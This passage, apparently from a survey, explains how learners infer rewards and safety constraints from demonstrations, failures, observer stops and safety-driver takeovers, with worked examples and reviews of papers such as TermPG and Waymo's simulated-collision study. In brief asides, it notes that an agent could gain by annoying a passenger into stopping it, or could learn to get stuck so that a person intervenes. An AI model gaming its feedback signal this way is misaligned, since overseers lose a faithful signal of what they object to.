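Someone who always drives at exactly the speed limit poses the same problem. They would probably like to go faster, but their speed doesn't show how much faster or how much the delay bothers them. Different reward estimates give different predictions once the rule changes. If the cap in the example were lifted, the true reward would predict that the expert takes the better action 88% of the time. A reward difference of 1.10 would predict 75%, and a difference of 5 would predict 99%.

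Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that active constraints generally enlarge the set of rewards that fit the behaviour. They also show that a learned reward is guaranteed to work under slightly different dynamics and any other constraint limits only if it matches the true reward up to a constant. Engineers who know a good deal about the task can ensure such a match by restricting the candidate rewards in advance, for example by excluding features that could reproduce the safety costs.

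A learner can infer a safety constraint from situations where the expert would have earned more reward by breaking it, but demonstrations in those situations provide the least information about the reward.

### Inventing the missing failures

A learner given only safe demonstrations can try to construct examples of failure. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, noticed that if a demonstration is optimal, any trajectory that completes the same task at a lower cost must break the unknown constraint, because otherwise the expert would have chosen it. Their program samples such trajectories, then looks for a set of unsafe cells such that every demonstration avoids them all and every sampled trajectory crosses at least one.

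The method needs the true dynamics, because a lower-cost trajectory is evidence of a constraint only if it is physically possible. It can also allow for imperfect experts whose cost is within a known factor of the optimum. If a demonstration may cost up to 10% more than necessary, the method can infer that a trajectory is unsafe only if it costs at least about 9% less than the demonstration.

Zhang, Chou and Chiu (2026), in *Learning Unknown Constraints Without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization*, extend the idea to systems with unknown dynamics. Their method works as follows:

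1. A neural network learns from the expert's recorded steps to predict the next state from the current state and action.
2. The program takes a stretch of 24 expert steps and adds random noise to the actions, 64 times over. The network predicts where each altered sequence would lead.
3. The program adds up the reward along each predicted path, plus an estimate of the reward that would follow. It keeps the paths that beat the expert's own actions when it runs those through the same network.
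4. A second network learns the constraint. It has to score the kept paths as unsafe on average and the expert's steps as safe.

The last step also uses the *Karush–Kuhn–Tucker conditions*, which describe the best solution to a constrained problem. If a small change to that solution would increase the reward, either the dynamics or a constraint whose limit the solution has reached must block it. The learned constraint has to block such changes along the expert's path where the dynamics do not.

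A lemma justifies keeping the paths that are better than the expert's. If the expert is optimal and both the predictions and the value estimates are exact, any such path must break the constraint at some step. For instance, a driver approaching the wall could have saved time by braking later, and an optimal driver would have done so if it were safe.

#### Results against methods that saw more data

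Zhang and colleagues compared their method mainly with ICSDICE, an earlier method that learns constraints from a fixed log. ICSDICE uses the expert data plus a set of weaker runs, some of which may break the constraint. The researchers measured how closely each learned unsafe region matched the true one by dividing the area the two share by the total area they cover. Across four simulated mazes, the new method averaged 0.71 and ICSDICE 0.43. Robots that planned with the new method's maps spent 4% to 9% of their time in the unsafe region, compared with 14% to 21% for ICSDICE.

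The harder tests used five simulated robots, each with a hidden limit on a quantity such as speed or joint angle. The table gives the average number of steps per 1,000 in which the robot broke its limit. In the last column, the new method had to use a reward learned by a neural network instead of the true reward formula.

| Task | What the hidden limit restricts | ICSDICE | New method | New method, learned reward |
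|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | Forward speed | 87.5 | 2.8 | 7.1 |
| Blocked Ant | Joint speeds | 82.3 | 15.3 | 89.4 |
| Blocked Hopper | Foot angle | 110.6 | 17.6 | 65.1 |
| HalfCheetah | Position | 83.0 | 54.3 | 133.5 |
| Walker | Forward speed | 170.1 | 74.3 | 138.0 |

With the true reward, the new method broke the limit less often than ICSDICE on every task, although ICSDICE's results varied so much between training runs that some of its averages are unreliable. With a learned reward, most of the advantage disappeared, and the new method did worse than ICSDICE on two tasks. Training the learned reward to match the slopes of the true one reduced violations on all five tasks, but this requires having the true reward already.

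The new method learned its constraint from 50,000 expert steps and none of the 200,000 weaker ones. In these five tasks, the robots' final policies were also trained on the weaker steps, except those the learned constraint had filtered out as unsafe.

Both parts of the training were necessary. A constraint trained only with the invented failures rejected every step in the mixed data, and robots that used it achieved almost nothing. A constraint trained only with the optimality conditions was too permissive on four of the five tasks.

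#### Dependence on the learned dynamics

The prediction network learns only from what the expert did, but the method uses it to predict what would have happened if the expert had acted differently. In the robot tasks, actions range from −1 to 1 and the added noise has a standard deviation of 2, so many of the altered action sequences are very different from the originals. Zhang and colleagues list the method's dependence on this network as a limitation.

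On each task, between 92% and 100% of the invented paths that were kept contained at least one state beyond the true limit. This is encouraging, but the background rate was also high on the Walker task, where 74% of the steps in the ordinary mixed data were beyond the limit, compared with 97% of the states in the kept paths. The states in the kept paths are predicted, so comparing them with the true limit can't show whether a real robot would have reached them. A state beyond the limit is still a correct example of danger even if the robot would never have reached it.

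A more worrying error occurs when a safe path looks better than the expert's and the method labels it unsafe. This can happen because the network is wrong or because the expert was being careful. Suppose drivers brake gently at 2.5 m/s² for comfort, starting 20 m from the wall. If the reward counts only time, every plan that starts braking between 20 m and 10 m from the wall looks better than theirs. The method labels all these plans unsafe, so the learned safety margin is twice what the car needs.

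Inventing failures probably doesn't avoid the result of Qadri and colleagues either. An invented path might end 4 m from the wall at 10 m/s, without having hit anything in its 24 steps. The lemma would discard this path, because its final state has no safe continuation and therefore a true value of minus infinity. But the value estimates come only from expert runs, which all ended well, so the program is likely to give that state a good value, keep the path and label it unsafe. The learned constraint would then cover the inevitable-failure set for the roads the experts drove on.

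### Putting real failures back

The alternative is to give the learner real failures. Shiarlis, Messias and Whiteson made an early attempt in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Failure* (2016), which looks for a reward that makes the learner resemble the successful demonstrations and differ from the failed ones. But a failed run can be mostly correct, as when a robot crosses a room perfectly and then drops a cup, so the learner has to work out which part of the run to avoid.

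Li, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *TW-CRL*, use timing to narrow it down. The name stands for time-weighted contrastive reward learning. The learner starts with successful demonstrations, practises in a simulator and adds its own successes and failures to the data. Each state in a successful run gets the label +w(t), and each state in a failed run gets −w(t). A neural network learns to predict these labels, and its predictions serve as the reward. At step t of a run with T steps, the weight is

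w(t) = 1 − (1 − f(t))^t, where f(t) = (e^(αt) − 1)/(e^(αT) − 1),

and α sets how sharply the weight rises towards the end.

The weights are based on *trap states*, from which no action can lead to the goal. For example, the robot can't pick up an object that has fallen off the table. Li, Gao and colleagues assume that every failed run ends in a trap state, so later states in the run are more likely to be traps. The function f(t) is the assumed hazard of falling into a trap at step t.

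In a maze with inescapable traps, the method earned an average return of 253, compared with 196 for the best of six other methods. In a harder maze, it earned 201 compared with 114. It was also clearly ahead when a robot arm had to push an object, and it tied for first when the arm only had to reach a point. With constant labels of +1 and −1 in place of the weights, it learned more slowly and ended with lower returns, as one would expect if good and bad runs share many of their early steps, because constant labels penalize those steps in a bad run as much as the final ones.

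### When the fatal mistake comes earlier

The trap mazes fit the assumption very well because an agent that enters a trap stays there until the 300 steps are up. Its last state is therefore a trap, and so are many of the states before it. Other failures do not follow this pattern.

In the icy road example, suppose the log records 10 frames per second. A driver going 10 m/s should brake 50 m from the wall but starts at 40 m. The car slides for about 5.5 seconds and hits the wall at 4.5 m/s. The final state is a trap, as the method assumes, but the crash became inevitable about 65 frames earlier. With the settings from the mazes (α = 2 and T = 300), the last four frames get weights above one half. The weight is 0.09 four steps before the end, 0.01 five steps before, and practically zero at the moment of the mistake. These weights follow the formula as printed; software that measured time in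 larger units would spread the weight over more frames.

The weights also differ from the probabilities they are meant to represent. Li, Gao and colleagues derive the formula for a constant hazard and then insert one that rises with time, which treats the current hazard as if it had applied at every earlier step. Two steps before the end, the formula gives a 99.6% chance that the agent is already in a trap. Correctly multiplying the rising hazards gives about 2%. The derivation therefore doesn't support the weighting, though it can still be useful because the researchers tune α for each task.

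Assigning the penalty so late does limited harm, provided the learner can practise. In the icy-road example, the learned reward penalises being within about 1.5 m of the wall at speed. With practice, a reinforcement-learning algorithm will discover that late braking leads there, and will learn to brake at 50 m. A penalty close to the wall may even transfer better to a dry road, because it is nearer to the failure set than to the inevitable-failure set. But a learner that has only a fixed log, or that looks just a few steps ahead, would get no warning at 50 m. And if the log doesn't record speed, the penalty applies to the space next to the wall, where other drivers park safely.

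The assumption causes more trouble when the last state isn't a trap. The method also counts a run as failed if it reaches the time limit before the goal. If a slow agent runs out of time one step from the goal, its final state gets the strongest possible negative label, even though success from there was easy. The effect of this label depends on how many successful runs pass through the same state and how late they reach it. For tasks without a clear success or failure, the method calls a run failed if its total reward falls below a threshold, and the last state may then be just the point where the recording stopped.

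In the version published in 2026, Li, Gao and colleagues make a weaker claim. They treat the last state as a proxy for states that trap a large proportion of policies, and acknowledge that a better policy might escape. This is more plausible, but it makes the label depend on the skill of the policy that failed, much as the constraints in Qadri and colleagues' experiment depended on the car's agility. A state that trapped a learner early in training may be harmless to it later, but the algorithm adds new runs to the data without removing the old ones.

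### Failures as warnings and successes as examples

Wang, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Demonstration with Failure Awareness for Safe Robot Navigation*, avoid having to decide which step of a failed run was the mistake. Their robot has to reach a target in an unfamiliar room using a laser scanner. The training data are 200,000 steps from a simulator, 90% from successful runs and the rest from runs that ended in a collision.

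The method trains a value estimate, which predicts how much reward will follow each action, on both successful runs and runs that crashed. An engineer sets a penalty for collisions, and training passes it back step by step to the actions that led to them. The policy learns only from the successful runs, and it copies actions with higher estimated value more strongly.

Failures can influence the robot only where successful runs differ. If some successful runs squeezed past a table leg and others went round it, crashes near the leg lower the value of squeezing past, and the policy becomes more likely to go round. If every successful run squeezed past, the policy has no other route to copy.

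The researchers tested each policy in three simulated rooms, with 50 trips per room and three repetitions.

| Training method | Reached the target | Collided |
|---|---|---|
| Failures for value, successes for imitation | 85.3% | 10.9% |
| Same algorithm, successes only | 83.3% | 12.3% |
| Behaviour cloning, successes only | 82.2% | 13.1% |
| Same algorithm, everything mixed together | 80.8% | 14.8% |

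Training on successful and failed demonstrations mixed together gave the worst results, which supports the warning that failed demonstrations make poor examples to copy. The benefit of including failures is less certain. The new method's collision rate was 1.4 percentage points lower than that of the same algorithm trained only on successes, but the standard deviation between runs was 1.6 points for the new method and 2.7 for the other. In tests with real robots, the new method completed its routes while the other methods collided or got stuck. The paper shows individual trajectories from these tests but doesn't report success rates over repeated trials.

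The comparison with the mixed data also changes two things at once. The new method kept failures out of the policy, but it also reduced their share of each training batch for the value estimate to 1.5%, compared with about 10% under ordinary mixing, to stop the robot from becoming too cautious. That lower share could account for some of the improvement.

In both *TW-CRL* and the navigation study, the failures used for training happened in simulators, where a crash does no real damage. An engineer without a good simulator would have to let real machines crash or learn from moments when a person intervened just before a crash.

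## Inferring what an observer objects to from when they stop the agent

When a person stops a machine, the record ends there, but it shows when the person would no longer tolerate the machine's behaviour. *Reinforcement Learning with a Terminator* (Tennenholtz, Merlis and colleagues, 2022) treats that moment as data. The agent has a reward for its task but no description of what the observer dislikes, so it has to infer this from when the observer ends the episode. The observer might be a passenger who overrides a self-driving car, or a user who abandons a recommender system after too many irritating suggestions.

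### A running total of annoyances

The model gives each action in each state a hidden cost, which measures how much it bothers the observer. If c_t is the cost of step t, the observer stops the agent at step h with probability

p_h = ρ(c_1 + c_2 + … + c_h − b), where ρ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)).

The bias b measures the observer's patience. With b = 6, the value in the paper's synthetic experiments, an observer with no complaints stops the agent about once in 400 steps. Once the total cost reaches 6, the chance of stopping the agent is 50% at each step. Costs can be negative, so good behaviour can make up for earlier mistakes.

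The probability p_h is a hazard, and the learner looks for the costs that make the recorded episodes most probable. An episode that the observer stops at step T contributes

log(1 − p_1) + … + log(1 − p_(T−1)) + log p_T

to the log-likelihood. The learner adds this up over all episodes and subtracts a small penalty for large costs, which keeps the estimates from running to extremes. Every step that the observer let pass has its own term, and this term counts against any costs that would have made a stop likely there. An episode that reaches its time limit has only terms of the form log(1 − p), so censored episodes need no special treatment.

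Suppose a car brakes hard (cost 2) and weaves between lanes (cost 4) on each of 1,000 short trips, braking first on half of them and weaving first on the other half. With b = 6, the passenger's chance of stopping the car is as follows.

| What the car has done so far | Total cost | Chance of a stop at that step |
|---|---|---|
| Braked hard | 2 | 1.8% |
| Weaved | 4 | 11.9% |
| Both, in either order | 6 | 50% |

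A learner that attributes each stop only to the last step would count about 229 stops in 940 braking steps (24%) and 305 in 991 weaving steps (31%). These rates correspond to annoyance values of 4.9 and 5.2. Both are too high, and the difference between them has almost disappeared. The learner would predict that a passenger ends 24% of trips after a single hard brake, when the true figure is 1.8%. If the trips continued with a step of ordinary driving, the passenger would stop half of the remaining trips there, and the learner would infer that ordinary driving is annoying too.

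The additive model can recover how much the passenger dislikes each kind of driving from the same trips. The evidence that braking is a minor annoyance comes mainly from the 491 trips on which the car braked first and the passenger let it continue. An analyst with only the 534 stops would not know how often the passenger had put up with either kind of driving.

### When stops carry little information

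How strongly an observer objects to something is easiest to estimate when the observer is equally likely to stop the agent or let it continue. Adding 1 to the observer's total objection then raises the chance of a stop from 50% to 73%. The same addition raises the chance only from 0.25% to 0.67% if the observer had no objections, and from 99.75% to 99.91% if the total was already 12.

If everything else is known, a cost estimated from n steps, each with a stop probability of p, has a standard error of about 1/√(n p(1 − p)). A standard error of 0.2 therefore takes 100 steps when p is 50%, but about 10,000 when p is 0.25% or 99.75%. At 99.75%, the observer also ends nearly every episode at the first step, so there are few later steps to learn from.

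Tennenholtz and colleagues define κ as the largest possible value of 1/(p(1 − p)), where p is the chance of a stop. It is 4 if that chance is always 50%, and about 400 if it can fall to 0.25%. They prove that the error in each estimated cost shrinks at least as fast as 1/√n, where n is the number of times the agent has taken that action in that state, although the bound grows with √κ. They can bound the error in individual costs because the learner gets information at every step. Earlier work on feedback that arrives only at the end of an episode bounded the overall error instead.

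Once an agent has learned to behave well, the observer seldom stops it, so it provides little new evidence about the costs it has yet to learn. This may not matter much, because an agent may not need accurate costs everywhere to find a good policy. The paper leaves this question open.

### The chance of a stop as a discount factor

Instead of a fixed discount factor, the agent uses its estimated chance of being allowed to continue. If C is the total cost so far, the value of an action is

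Q(s, a, C) = r(s, a) + (1 − ρ(C − b)) × the expected value of the next step.

With b = 6, the factor is 0.9975 for a passenger with no complaints, 0.88 after weaving and 0.5 after both annoyances. (The paper gives the factor for zero costs as ρ(−b), but that is the chance of a stop. It should be 1 − ρ(−b).) The agent must track C because the same position on the road is worth less with an irritated passenger. The paper proves that the agent can choose the best action from the current state and C alone.

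In this formula, the agent avoids annoying the passenger only because it earns no more reward after a stop. That works in the paper because rewards are never negative. If each minute of driving gave the agent a negative reward, as in the courier example, it could gain by annoying the passenger into ending the trip, much as negative rewards led simulated robots to fall over. Even with positive rewards, an agent close to its time limit has little reason to avoid annoying the passenger, because it has little reward left to lose.

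### The driving game

Tennenholtz and colleagues tested their method, TermPG, in a game called Backseat Driver. A car on an endless five-lane road earns reward for the vehicles it has overtaken. At each decision it can change lanes or stay in its lane, and a collision ends the episode.

In the first experiment, collecting coins annoys the observer. Each coin adds 1 to the total annoyance, and the observer forgets coins after 30 decisions. The agent can see the coins but can learn that they matter only from being stopped. Three neural networks estimate how much its actions annoy the observer, and the agent uses the lowest estimate, so it still tries actions whose effect is uncertain.

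The second experiment used human judgements. Five supervisors watched replays of agents that ranged from random to expert and stopped them when the driving felt uncomfortable. They often did so when a car switched lanes back and forth for no apparent reason. A classifier trained on their 512 stops then served as a simulated observer in the game.

The table gives the average reward and standard deviation, with five training runs for each main method. Plain policy gradient, the simplest baseline, shifts the policy towards actions that earned more reward and has no model of the observer.

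| Method | Coins | Simulated human observer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain policy gradient | 5.3 ± 0.8 | 4.9 ± 1.5 |
| Policy gradient with memory | 3.4 ± 0.2 | 5.0 ± 1.8 |
| Policy gradient, fixed penalty for a stop | 5.9 ± 1.4 | 7.4 ± 1.7 |
| TermPG | 8.7 ± 1.4 | 8.3 ± 1.3 |
| TermPG, fixed penalty for a stop | 8.4 ± 1.3 | 7.7 ± 0.3 |
| TermPG, estimated costs subtracted from reward | 6.0 ± 0.8 | 11.8 ± 1.5 |
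| TermPG with an ordinary fixed discount | 6.9 ± 0.6 | 5.9 ± 0.7 |

With the simulated human observer, TermPG scored 8.3 and a simple fixed penalty scored 7.4, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. Also subtracting the estimated costs from TermPG's reward raised its score to 11.8, a clear improvement. The paper says that adding penalties to TermPG made no great difference in this condition, which is true of the fixed penalty but not of the estimated costs. In the coin experiment, subtracting the estimated costs lowered the score from 8.7 to 6.0. Results on four simplified Atari games were similarly mixed, and the paper recommends tuning the penalties for each task.

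The varying discount seems to matter a good deal, but some of the gain may come from giving more weight to distant rewards. The baselines used a fixed factor of 0.99, which reduces a reward 100 steps away to 37% of its value. With a calm observer and b = 6, TermPG's factor reduces it only to 78%. A baseline with a longer fixed horizon would have helped to separate the effect of the longer horizon from that of varying the discount.

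The score also measures overtaking, not comfort. A higher score means the agent collected more reward before its episodes ended. The paper reports that the estimated costs quickly approached the reference costs in both experiments, which is more direct evidence that the agent learned what the observer disliked. But no person stopped the agent while it was learning, and the simulated observer combined five people into one.

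### Additive costs and limited memory

The main limitation stated in the paper is the model's additive form. A passenger might tolerate one near miss but not forgive a second, which a sum of fixed costs can't represent. *Reinforcement Learning with History-Dependent Dynamic Contexts* (2023) presents the termination model as a special case of a broader family in which the hidden condition can have more than two values and can affect how later actions count. An irritated passenger could then judge the same lane change more harshly than a calm one.

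The practical version of the model also assumes that the observer forgets a cost completely after a fixed window of steps. A window of 35 decisions fitted the human stops best. Using the wrong window length hurt performance only to a limited extent. With the simulated human observer, TermPG scored 7.2 when its window was half the correct length and 8.4 when it was double.

In *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026), eight participants supervised simulated robot arms that were learning three tasks. They could take control at any time. The quality of the robot's current action was nearly the same when participants took over as when they didn't. They tended to step in after the robot had made little progress for a while.

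The paper's model of this behaviour compares the estimated value of the current state with that of the state k steps earlier, and makes an intervention more likely if the gain is below a threshold. This gain is the sum of the gains at each of the last k steps, so the model also keeps a running total over those steps, in which each step without progress adds to the observer's impatience. The finding therefore supports the general shape of the termination model, though the paper uses a sharp threshold where the termination model uses a smooth curve.

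However, the rule is weak at predicting individual interventions. On new data it predicted 61% of them, but only 17.5% of its predictions were correct, compared with 11.4% for a rule that used only the current action and 8.4% for random guesses made at the same rate as real interventions. According to the paper, participants intervened when the robot was unsuccessful or making too little progress. If they had been told to do this, the instructions may have produced part of the result.

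### The observer's nerves and attention

The model assumes that b is the same for everyone and that the observer is always watching. Inattention at a constant rate does little harm to the estimates. If the passenger in the earlier example looks at a phone half the time, at random, the probability of a stop halves in every situation. Given plenty of uneventful driving, the learner mostly compensates by raising b to about 6.7, and its estimates for braking and weaving fall slightly, to 1.7 and 3.9.

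The estimates go wrong when the passenger's attention depends on the situation. Suppose the passenger watches closely in town but notices only one in ten things the car does on the motorway. Weaving there then leads to a stop 1.2% of the time instead of 11.9%. With b still at 6, the learner would estimate the penalty for weaving on motorways at 1.6 instead of 4, and the car would weave more there, where the passenger is less likely to notice.

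Nervousness causes a similar error. A passenger with b = 4 behaves like one with b = 6 who starts every trip with a cost of 2. If nervous passengers travel mainly when it rains, the learner will attribute their early stops to the rain. An engineer could give each passenger a separate b, but that needs several trips per person and doesn't help if the same person is more nervous in the rain.

Records of people using coding agents show how hard it is to separate these causes. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from developers who had agreed to share them. Users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but objected in other ways, such as correcting it or reporting a failure, in 45.7%. A learner that treated every uninterrupted turn as approval would miss most of the objections.

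In sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the committed code, 65% of the lines it produced ended up in the final version, compared with 56% where human and agent shared the work. Baumann and colleagues point out that the higher rate could be due to better code or less scrutiny. Some users also changed their goals partway through a session, so an interruption doesn't necessarily mean the agent did something wrong.

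The rate of interruptions can also change because the form of supervision changes. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* describes a study by Anthropic in which experienced users let its coding agent work for long periods without approving each step, yet interrupted it more often during complex tasks. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* treats the increase as small. Users who stop approving each step can no longer object by refusing one, so they have to interrupt, and the log would then record the same objection as an interruption instead of a refusal.

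### Stopping as a choice about the future

In the termination model, people stop an agent because of what it has already done. They may also stop it because of what they think it is about to do. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) build their account on this second reason in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*. They treat many kinds of human behaviour, including demonstrations, corrections and switching a robot off, as choices that reveal a reward.

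A person who can switch a robot off chooses between two trajectories. In one, the robot does what it did up to that point and then stays where it is until time runs out. In the other, it carries on as it would have done. If R is the total reward of a trajectory, the noisy choice rule from the courier example gives the chance of switching off as

ρ(β[R(halted) − R(continued)]).

This is the same curve as in the termination model, but it depends on different steps. Both trajectories share the steps before the stop, so if R is a sum over steps, the rewards for those steps cancel out. The formula therefore can't explain why a passenger stops a car because it has been weaving for ten minutes, if the rest of the trip would have been smooth. The termination model has the opposite weakness. If a supervisor stops a robot just before it hits someone, that model attributes the stop to the harmless-looking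 steps before it.

The forward-looking account can attach a penalty to a crash that never happened. Suppose operators can halt the courier robot in the loading bay. Halting it costs 10 in delay, while letting it finish costs 2 for the remaining minutes plus the risk of a crash. If operators halt it half the time when the risk is 8%, the two options must be equally good to them, so the crash must be worth 8/0.08 = 100. That penalty belongs to crashing and not to the bay, which the learner in the original example could not work out. But the learner needs to know the 8%, and a log in which operators prevented the crashes doesn't provide it. (Safety drivers in self-driving cars create the same difficulty.)

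Jeon and colleagues warn that the learner may be wrong about which options the person was choosing between. A supervisor who wasn't looking did not choose to let the robot continue, but the formula counts their silence as that choice. It also matters how else the person could have objected. Someone who switches a robot off when they could have nudged it aside shows that they thought a nudge was not enough.

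*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) still uses the formula as one of several models of human feedback from which a robot can learn a reward.

In *MILE* (Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2025), the decision also depends on what the person expects the robot to do and how much effort it takes to step in. The model predicts an intervention when the person's own action would be better than the one they expect from the robot by enough to outweigh that effort. For example, someone is more likely to step in when a robot arm moves quickly towards a glass jar than towards a plastic one. As in the termination model, moments without an intervention are also evidence, here that the robot was doing well enough.

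In a study with ten participants and a real robot arm, this model predicted interventions better than a neural network trained on earlier rounds. The model assumes that people accurately predict what the robot will do. If they expect it to fail when it wouldn't, they will interrupt good behaviour, and the learner may count that behaviour as bad. Korkmaz and Bıyık also acknowledge that the model uses only the current state, whereas people sometimes wait to see whether the robot will recover. The participants in the *Q-OIL* study apparently did this.

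### Training on interventions directly

Many engineers don't estimate what the observer objects to and instead use each intervention directly as a training signal. *Res-HIL* (2026) penalizes the step just before an intervention by a fixed amount and the steps before that by smaller amounts. This is easy to implement and spreads the blame over more than one step. But the penalty depends only on how close a step was to the intervention, so a harmless step just before it gets the largest penalty, while a much earlier step that annoyed the observer gets none.

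Penalising stops also doesn't specify what the agent should do instead. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* describes a simulated lunar lander whose supervisor stops it if it descends too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid stops stayed away from the ground altogether. To prevent this, the paper starts with a policy that reflects some knowledge of the task, often one trained to imitate demonstrations, and keeps the new policy close to it. The result then depends on how good the first policy was. TermPG avoids the original problem because the driving game separately rewards overtaking, so the stops only have to supply what that reward leaves out.

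When people take control instead of just pressing stop, the learner also gets data on what they do next. Teegavarapu and colleagues found that these corrections were often poor. On average, the task would take 3.2 times as long after a correction as after the best possible action, compared with 1.9 times as long after an action from an ordinary demonstration. Thirty percent of the interventions moved the robot further from its goal.

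The method therefore adds a small bonus to the corrected steps, which encourages the robot to explore near them without having to copy them exactly. It also prevents the bonus from raising the value of the steps before the intervention, because otherwise the robot could learn to get stuck so that someone would help.

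## Safety-driver takeovers in self-driving cars

Companies that test self-driving cars on public roads often have a trained operator sit behind the wheel, watch the traffic and take over if something looks wrong. A learner can use these interventions to infer what people object to. But they also make it harder to measure how safe the car is, because a takeover ends the automated part of the drive and nobody sees whether the car would have crashed.

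### What the log can show

Each stretch of automated driving begins when the operator switches the automation on and ends in a takeover or a crash. These are competing risks, since whichever comes first prevents the other. Suppose a test fleet has one takeover per 1,000 miles and one crash per 100,000 miles, both at constant rates.

The *cause-specific hazard* of a crash is the ordinary hazard with only crashes counted as events. Here it is the rate of crashes per mile among cars that are still driving themselves under an operator's supervision, which is 1 per 100,000 miles in the example.

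The *cumulative incidence* is the chance that a stretch has ended in a crash by distance t. If crashes have a constant hazard a and takeovers a constant hazard b, it equals

a/(a + b) × (1 − e^(−(a + b)t)).

At 10,000 miles, this gives a 0.99% probability that a stretch of test driving has ended in a crash instead of a takeover. The probability hardly rises after that, because almost every stretch has ended in a takeover by then. Analysts can estimate both quantities from an ordinary log, as *Semiparametric regression on cumulative incidence function with interval-censored competing risks data* explains.

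A company that wants to remove the operator instead needs to know how often the car would crash if nobody could take over. Treating takeovers like the 3-minute time limit on the loading-bay recordings and carrying the crash hazard forward gives a 9.5% chance of a crash in 10,000 miles, but this is correct only if takeovers are unrelated to impending crashes. That is unlikely, since the operator's job is to prevent crashes. *Hazards Constitute Key Quantities for Analyzing, Interpreting and Understanding Time‐to‐Event Data* warns against this inference. A competing event can be treated as harmless censoring when estimating the hazard, but the result doesn't show what would happen if the competing event were removed.

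### One log, many crash rates

In 100,000 miles, the example fleet has 100 takeovers and one crash. If a share p of the takeovers prevented a crash, the cars would crash 1 + 100p times per 100,000 miles without safety drivers.

| Share of takeovers that prevented a crash | Crashes per 100,000 miles without an operator | Chance of a crash within 10,000 miles |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 9.5% |
| 1% | 2 | 18% |
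| 5% | 6 | 45% |
| All | 101 | over 99.9% |

Every row produces the same log. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that this problem is general. He considered laboratory animals exposed to several possible causes of death. The experiment shows when each animal died and from which cause, but a researcher may want to know how long the animals would live if only one of the causes existed. Tsiatis showed that the observations don't determine the answer unless the researcher assumes that the causes act independently, which the observations can't directly verify.

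According to a set of notes titled *Heckman and Honoré (1989)*, however the causes are actually related, some model with independent causes predicts exactly the same data. An analyst who assumes independence can therefore always find a model that fits, even for a fleet in which every takeover prevented a crash. Tsiatis warned that results based on this customary assumption "may have no resemblance to reality".

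One alternative is to report *bounds*, the lowest and highest crash rates consistent with the log. Here they are 1 and 101 crashes per 100,000 miles, provided that no takeover itself caused a crash. Driving ten times as far would not narrow this range, because the takeovers would increase along with the crashes. But if reviewers could establish that 90 of the 100 takeovers happened for harmless reasons, such as the end of a shift, the upper bound would fall to 11.

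Another is *sensitivity analysis*, which asks how wrong an assumption would have to be to overturn a conclusion. Suppose the company says that its car would crash fewer than 5 times per 100,000 miles without an operator. That is true as long as fewer than 4% of takeovers prevented a crash. The log can't show whether the share is below 4%, but engineers can now argue about a specific number, using video or simulation. (If the log records what prompted each takeover, and operators sometimes let similar situations continue, inverse probability weighting can also help.)

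### Waymo's simulated collisions

Waymo, which runs a robotaxi service, used simulation to estimate what would have happened without its operators' takeovers. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020) covers 6.1 million miles that its cars drove around Phoenix in 2019 with an operator present, plus 65,000 miles without one. The cars had 20 real contacts with other vehicles or people, including trivial ones. Simulation suggested that another 27 takeovers had prevented a contact. In two of the real contacts, the operator had already taken over, and the simulated outcome without the takeover was worse. The paper counts those two by their simulated outcome, so its totals are 18 actual and 29 simulated contacts.

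The method works as follows:

1. A simulator starts with the car's position, speed and acceleration just before the takeover. It runs the software that the car was using that day on the recorded sensor data, and predicts the next few seconds of driving.
2. The program compares this path with the recorded paths of other road users. If they never overlap, it counts no contact.
3. If they do overlap, a model of human behaviour replaces the other road user's recorded movement, and the program checks again.
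4. If there is still a contact, analysts estimate its severity from the speed, the angle and what the car hit.

The third step is necessary because other people would have reacted to what the automated car did. In the paper's example, the car begins to slow for a pedestrian who isn't going to cross, so the operator takes over and drives on, and the driver behind has no reason to brake. In the simulation, the automated car slows down and the recorded path of the car behind runs into it, although a real driver would probably have braked.

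The behaviour model assumes that when events depart from what people expected, they brake or swerve after a delay, within the limits of human ability. Waymo calibrated it on records of real crashes and near-crashes. The model gives a single response to each situation, but real reaction times vary, and a slightly slower driver might not have stopped in time. In one case, a car was coming the wrong way at night, and the researchers assumed its driver would not react because they judged that the driver was probably impaired or very tired. The simulated Waymo stopped, and the other car hit it at 29 mph.

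The procedure can also bias the collision count downwards, because it uses the behaviour model only when the paths overlap, so the model can remove a contact but never add one. If another driver avoided the Waymo after a takeover, the simulation keeps that reaction, even though the driver might have reacted differently to the automated car. Schwall and colleagues acknowledge that some simulated near misses could have been real collisions, for instance if the other person had been distracted, and that some simulated collisions might never have happened.

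More than 99.9% of takeovers led to no simulated contact. Since the simulation found 27 contacts, there must have been more than 27,000 takeovers, or at least one about every 226 miles. Most were routine, because the paper counts every time the automation disengaged, whatever the reason. The simulated contacts still raised the total from 20 to 47. If the simulation wrongly showed no contact for just one takeover in 1,000, it missed about as many contacts as it found.

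The takeovers also hid some kinds of collision much more than others.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, mostly at junctions | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touched the stationary car | 1 | 2 |

In all 14 actual rear-end contacts, another vehicle hit the Waymo from behind. An operator can do little to prevent that, but could often avoid a collision when another driver pulled out at a junction. The eight most serious events were severe enough to set off an airbag. Five of them were simulated, and four of those five were angled collisions. Someone who studied only the actual contacts would miss these five events and conclude that the main danger was being hit from behind.

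### Driving with nobody at the wheel

A car with nobody at the wheel has no safety driver to prevent a crash. Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles this way by the end of June 2026, about 44 times the distance in the 2020 study. According to Waymo, they were in 0.67 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers in the same areas. For crashes with a serious injury or death, the rates were 0.01 and 0.21. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) summarises a 2025 Waymo study of 56.7 million miles, which found that the largest reduction was in collisions between vehicles at intersections.

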